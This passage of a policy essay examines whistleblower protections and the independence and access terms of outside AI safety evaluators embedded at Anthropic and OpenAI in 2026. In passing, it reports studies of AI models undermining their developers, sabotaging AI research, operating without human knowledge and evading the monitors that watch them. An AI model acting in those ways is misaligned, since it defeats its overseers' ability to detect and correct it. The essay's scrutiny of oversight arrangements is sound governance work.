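But the protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues in similar roles who can investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. The law would more easily cover Korbak's internal complaints than his conversations with METR, even though those conversations were part of his job.

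The strength of a claim also depends on what the employee discloses. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An engineer would have a strong claim if she found that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon and that the company plans to release it anyway. An engineer who argues that a new design will make future models harder to monitor may be raising a more important concern, but she would struggle to show a specific danger. Carmen Segarra's lawsuit against the New York Fed failed for a related reason.

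Developers could fill much of this gap themselves. They could give staff written rules on what to discuss with outside evaluators and through which channels, and promise written reasons to anyone they dismiss over such contact. Anthropic has done part of this by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, so an engineer there can at least check the rule before talking to METR.

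## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

An evaluator employed by an outside body avoids several of the engineer's problems but still depends on the developer for access. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators in, then offered quite different terms.

### Employee-level access without a job

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, worked at Anthropic as a contractor so that he could use its models for a research project much as its staff did. He had to keep the company's secrets. He argued that this could be a very good arrangement for safety research, partly because outside researchers would avoid some of the conflicts of interest and undue influence that come with a job at a developer. He thought avoiding them was especially important for people working on developers' safety policies, since they might later become outside evaluators.

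Outside evaluators who work inside an AI developer don't depend on it for salary or shares, as employees do, but they do depend on it for access. If their work is impossible without that company's models, they have a reason to stay welcome there. They are also bound by confidentiality, so the company has some say in what they can tell others. They still have a conflict of interest, though it is probably smaller than an employee's.

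Most outside evaluators had much less access than Greenblatt. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models with their own methods, but these groups examined the models, not the company. Some also worked under restrictive contracts. In 2025 METR reviewed experiments that OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. METR (2025) said that a nondisclosure agreement had required it to submit its public account of the review to OpenAI for approval. The review was deliberately narrow, and METR gave its 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

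A reviewer who works from outside also has to trust what the company sends. After reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, METR warned that its own practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. An evaluator who works inside the company can check some of its claims directly against its records.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 led to a much more intrusive inquiry. On 28 July, METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. OpenAI then let two METR employees and Greenblatt, whom METR had hired as a contractor, investigate on its premises.

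According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three evaluators initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days of work on site. Their report, published on 26 August, covered how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It was not a general audit of OpenAI's safety practices.

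The investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers and are much less reliable, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output often left out key details or was overconfident. Mother Jones concludes that the study was not exactly complete. That is fair, but the investigators disclosed the weakness themselves, so readers can allow for it.

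METR took no payment, following the rule in its *Featured Research* that it accepts none for its risk assessments. Its dependence came from the schedule, because investigators who have two days and need more have to hope for another invitation. There is no evidence that this softened the August report, but a fixed period agreed in advance would have removed the doubt.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside several developers could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR said in the report that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its choices. This fits Acemoglu's point that an auditor can go easy on someone without being bribed.

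METR staff have also made visits of about three weeks to both Anthropic and OpenAI to stress-test the systems that monitor AI agents.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He said the evaluators should check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.

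OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia thought that each company was responsible for safety and should not release a product it had doubts about, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

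The White House accord, which both Anthropic and OpenAI signed later that month, requires less. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under either description, a company could comply by hiring a firm for a short review from outside, without giving it a desk in the building, ongoing access or a right to publish. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI justified its new agreements by citing the accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

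### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. As CNA describes them, they sort outside evaluators into three levels:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
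- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but they can publicly challenge them.
- At the third, they also have employee-like access. METR is the only organisation there.

According to Clubic, new partners start with limited access and publication rights while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more of both after the current review. This is sensible for security, but it means SecureBio has most to gain from pleasing Anthropic while it is writing a report that Anthropic can still block. An accountant on rotation through internal audit is in a similar position when she audits the division she hopes to join. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing the conditions for getting more access and publication rights, and confirming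 that an evaluator's findings don't affect the decision.

The six members of the METR team have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged communications, and details of the models' architecture, or internal design.

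Withholding customer data is the easiest of these restrictions to justify, since customers never agreed to share it with METR. Legal privilege is a normal protection too, but if Anthropic's lawyers lead the investigation of a serious incident, some of the most candid documents about it may be privileged, and METR would have to reconstruct what happened from other records.

The exclusion of architecture affects the evaluation most. A model's design can determine how much of its reasoning researchers can read, the subject of Balesni's proposal at OpenAI before his dismissal. An evaluator who knows nothing about the design may therefore miss a reason a monitoring system will stop working. Anthropic is concerned that evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the matter is important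 enough. The effect on METR's work will depend on how quickly Anthropic grants requests for these details, so METR's reports should mention any refusals.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted content. METR's position is much stronger than in 2025, when OpenAI had to approve its text.

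The information barrier around the embedded team also keeps out other METR researchers, which further protects Anthropic. METR (2026) explains that it assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". But the barrier also makes the evaluation harder to check. In most research organisations, colleagues from outside a project read the draft and look for mistakes. If only six people at METR can see the evidence, and they spend their days among Anthropic's staff, fewer people can notice when those six have begun to see things as the company does.

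### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Each agreement has its own subject, length and rules. OpenAI says the assessors will get access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The resources it lists include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

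Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed terms. According to thezvi, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

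Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.

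Transluce has a more specialised task. It will spend six weeks on its first assessment, looking for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after the later stages of training. It may not share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information would cover one of the engineer's concerns, whether anyone acts on her results.

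Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, and thezvi compares it to contract work. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to improve alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. This may well make models safer, but if Goodfire later gave an opinion on whether OpenAI's models were safe, it would be judging a process it had helped to run. Internal auditors call this self-review. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI is not an ordinary client, because it was recently a possible buyer.

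The table compares the main arrangements. "Not stated" means that the announcements and news reports discussed here do not specify the term.

| Arrangement | People | Duration | Access | Staff interviews | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August inquiry at OpenAI | Two METR staff and Greenblatt | Six days on site | Logs of the Hugging Face attack | Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact | Report published on 26 August |
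| METR at Anthropic | Six | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Staff may talk to the team as to a colleague | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | One review at a time | What Anthropic grants for a narrow question | Not stated | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Approved staff; others after Apollo informs OpenAI | Two reports after redactions; special rules for what staff say |
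| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from one training run | Not stated | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Approved researchers | After redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI |

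### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees would find it hard to do their jobs if they could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read Slack.

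Suppose the engineer works at OpenAI and wants to tell an Apollo assessor that her team skipped a test. She is not on the list of approved staff, so the assessor has to inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, and doing so would probably reveal who she is. If they do talk, Apollo cannot publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Anthropic, she could walk over to the METR team's desks and tell them, unless the matter fell into one of the excluded categories.

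There is a reasonable argument for the rule on confirmation. The engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an assessor should not publish a serious accusation based on one person's informal remark. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A company that refuses often will look bad. The rule on informing OpenAI before the conversation is much harder to defend, because it discourages the engineer from offering information without making that information more accurate. She has even more reason to hold back after colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over contacts with outsiders.

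OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and aimed at the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims.

Studying a narrow question in depth has advantages. Apollo's four claims are specific enough that a reader can later check whether the evidence supported each one. A team free to look at everything in a large company may spend months learning how it works and never examine any one claim thoroughly. OpenAI's general list of resources also includes source code, while Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture, so an assessor at OpenAI might see technical material that METR's team at Anthropic does not.

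Still, these advantages do not make the access employee-like. The projects are short, OpenAI controls most of the contacts, and in many cases it approves each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge. Korbak concluded that OpenAI was quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". He is in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support him on this point. OpenAI's claim that the agreements help it meet the accord is also plausible, since the accord promises less.

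### Trade secrets and rival developers

The developers limit access mainly because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes a model twice as capable for the same money, a competitor would pay a great deal to know about it, and an evaluator needs to know about it to judge how fast the risks are growing. According to CNA, an unnamed person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

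The problem is worse when an evaluator works for several developers. METR, for example, assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. An information barrier can stop METR's team at Anthropic from sharing files with its team at OpenAI, but someone who moves between the two will still remember what she learned. Even if she keeps every secret, she might not be able to help asking better questions about a method she has seen succeed elsewhere. A cooling-off period between developers would help, but METR would then need more qualified people.

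A nonprofit evaluator that holds the secrets of several leading developers is an attractive target, so a developer is right to ask how well it can protect those secrets. METR's *Updates* records two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

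These are good reasons for security checks, information barriers and redactions, but weaker reasons for restricting which employees may speak to an evaluator. The evaluator has already promised confidentiality, and the developer can remove secrets before publication. Limiting conversations may prevent an employee from revealing a secret the evaluator does not need, but it also prevents the evaluator from hearing about problems that nobody on the approved list knows of or wants to mention.

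METR had suggested its own minimum terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. They included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement provides a good deal of openness about redactions but does not let Apollo privately interview whichever employees it chooses. OpenAI could easily add an approved way for any employee to speak to an assessor without the company learning their name.

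### The evaluators' own conflict rules

METR and Apollo take opposite approaches to payment. METR, which relies on donations, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Apollo asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says that it wants evaluation to grow into a proper industry, as auditing did elsewhere, and that evaluators should be paid fairly until better mechanisms exist.

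Apollo also refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and no one with a financial interest in an organisation may take part in evaluating it.

These rules deal well with an individual who owns shares and with a client that offers a bonus for good news, but an evaluator still has a reason to please a client that might hire it again. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of OpenAI models in November and December 2025 and again for GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI is a regular client. Apollo has still published unwelcome results about OpenAI's models. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research and scored almost perfectly on the tasks. It also declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's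 Claude Opus 4.6. These examples show that Apollo does not always give developers what they would like, but not whether it would have been harsher without the prospect of more work.

METR does not depend on developers for its next contract, but it makes significant use of free tokens, which are credits for using AI companies' models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped providing them after a critical report, METR would have to pay for some of its ordinary research or do less of it. METR's new funding makes this threat less serious, but readers could judge the risk better if each report gave the value of the tokens METR had received from the developer in the past year.

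Apollo's rule on financial interests names recusal as the remedy, so it is more specific than METR's published promise to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. Anthropic's own criteria also bar the team inside the company from holding equity.

The main complaint against METR is about its personal and social ties, not money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Other critics point to its origins in the same AI safety movement from which Anthropic draws support. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw, and gives the example of an auditor who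 had lived with or dated people at the client.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already has a rule of this kind for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Such a rule can remove one METR researcher from the team, but it does little about ordinary friendships. If nearly everyone qualified to evaluate an advanced model has friends at the leading developers, recusal would leave almost nobody to do the work. METR could recruit some evaluators from fields such as banking supervision or aviation safety and pair them with technical staff. These recruits would know less about AI but would have fewer friends at the developers.

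METR also developed an early version of the idea that AI companies should increase their safeguards as their models become more capable. Several companies, including Anthropic, have adopted policies based on this idea, and METR now helps to check those policies. An evaluator from METR can check whether Anthropic follows its policy without reviewing METR's own work. But judging whether the policy is strict enough partly means reviewing that work, so someone without METR's history should also judge it.

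Gyges also objects, on grounds that have less to do with conflicts of interest, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and the right to publish without a veto partly answers the second objection. But METR still has far less power than resident bank examiners. It can tell the public what it has found, but it cannot stop a release, and nothing in the announcement obliges Anthropic to keep the team.

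### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic's first embedded partner was Accenture, a large consulting firm. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models, test their safeguards, and try to make them misbehave to expose weaknesses. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation.

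On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, as quoted by The Straits Times, are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should not do other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

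Accenture appears to meet the first condition, and nothing in the announcement suggests that its pay depends on its findings. It does not meet the condition on other business. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that Accenture helps companies and governments in many industries adopt AI. A report that Claude was unsafe could make those services harder to sell, and it would embarrass a partner in a large joint investment. Accenture's other business therefore gives it a financial reason to be lenient, even if its pay for the evaluation does not.

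Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture are also hard to reconcile with the financial independence it demanded of evaluators four weeks later. Anthropic argues that the work is too urgent to wait for another source of funding, and that in the long term the money should come from a pool or from government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying the evaluator while preferring that somebody else did. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the weakness, but the admission does not change Accenture's incentives.

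One defence of the choice could be that a firm as large as Accenture can survive losing a client more easily than a small evaluator can. Accenture also knows how businesses use AI, which most research nonprofits don't. The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro reports that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. If several developers paid it for evaluations, it would depend less on any one of them. But its wider business depends on companies continuing to buy AI services, so it would have a reason not to alarm them whichever developer it was evaluating.

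Pooled funding would remove only part of the conflict of interest. If Anthropic paid into a fund and still chose Accenture, Accenture would still depend on Anthropic for the work. The two companies' joint business group would also remain. A fairer arrangement would let the fund's managers choose the evaluator and exclude any firm that sells the developer's products.

Until such a fund exists, Accenture could do the work that is easiest to check, such as testing filters against attacks that another organisation can repeat. It should not make the final judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic had not given Accenture its highest level of access by 15 October, so Accenture's findings did not have to be given the same weight as METR's.

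### What the evaluators have published

METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report months before its team moved into Anthropic's office, so the terms under which the team works there cannot explain that criticism. It would be more useful to know whether METR remains as frank after its team has shared an office with Anthropic's staff for months.

The first evidence is mildly encouraging. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, and the second again took a less favourable view than the company. METR also published, with heavy redactions, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio said a report on that subject prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. But these publications appeared within weeks of the new access, too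 soon for anyone to have grown comfortable. If METR's later reports are gentler, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has lost some independence or seen better evidence.

OpenAI's assessors have had less time. On 23 November, a week after the assessment was agreed, METR's list of publications included nothing from it. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, they will end in mid-March 2027. Apollo's reports should show how often OpenAI refused to confirm what employees had said, if they said anything.
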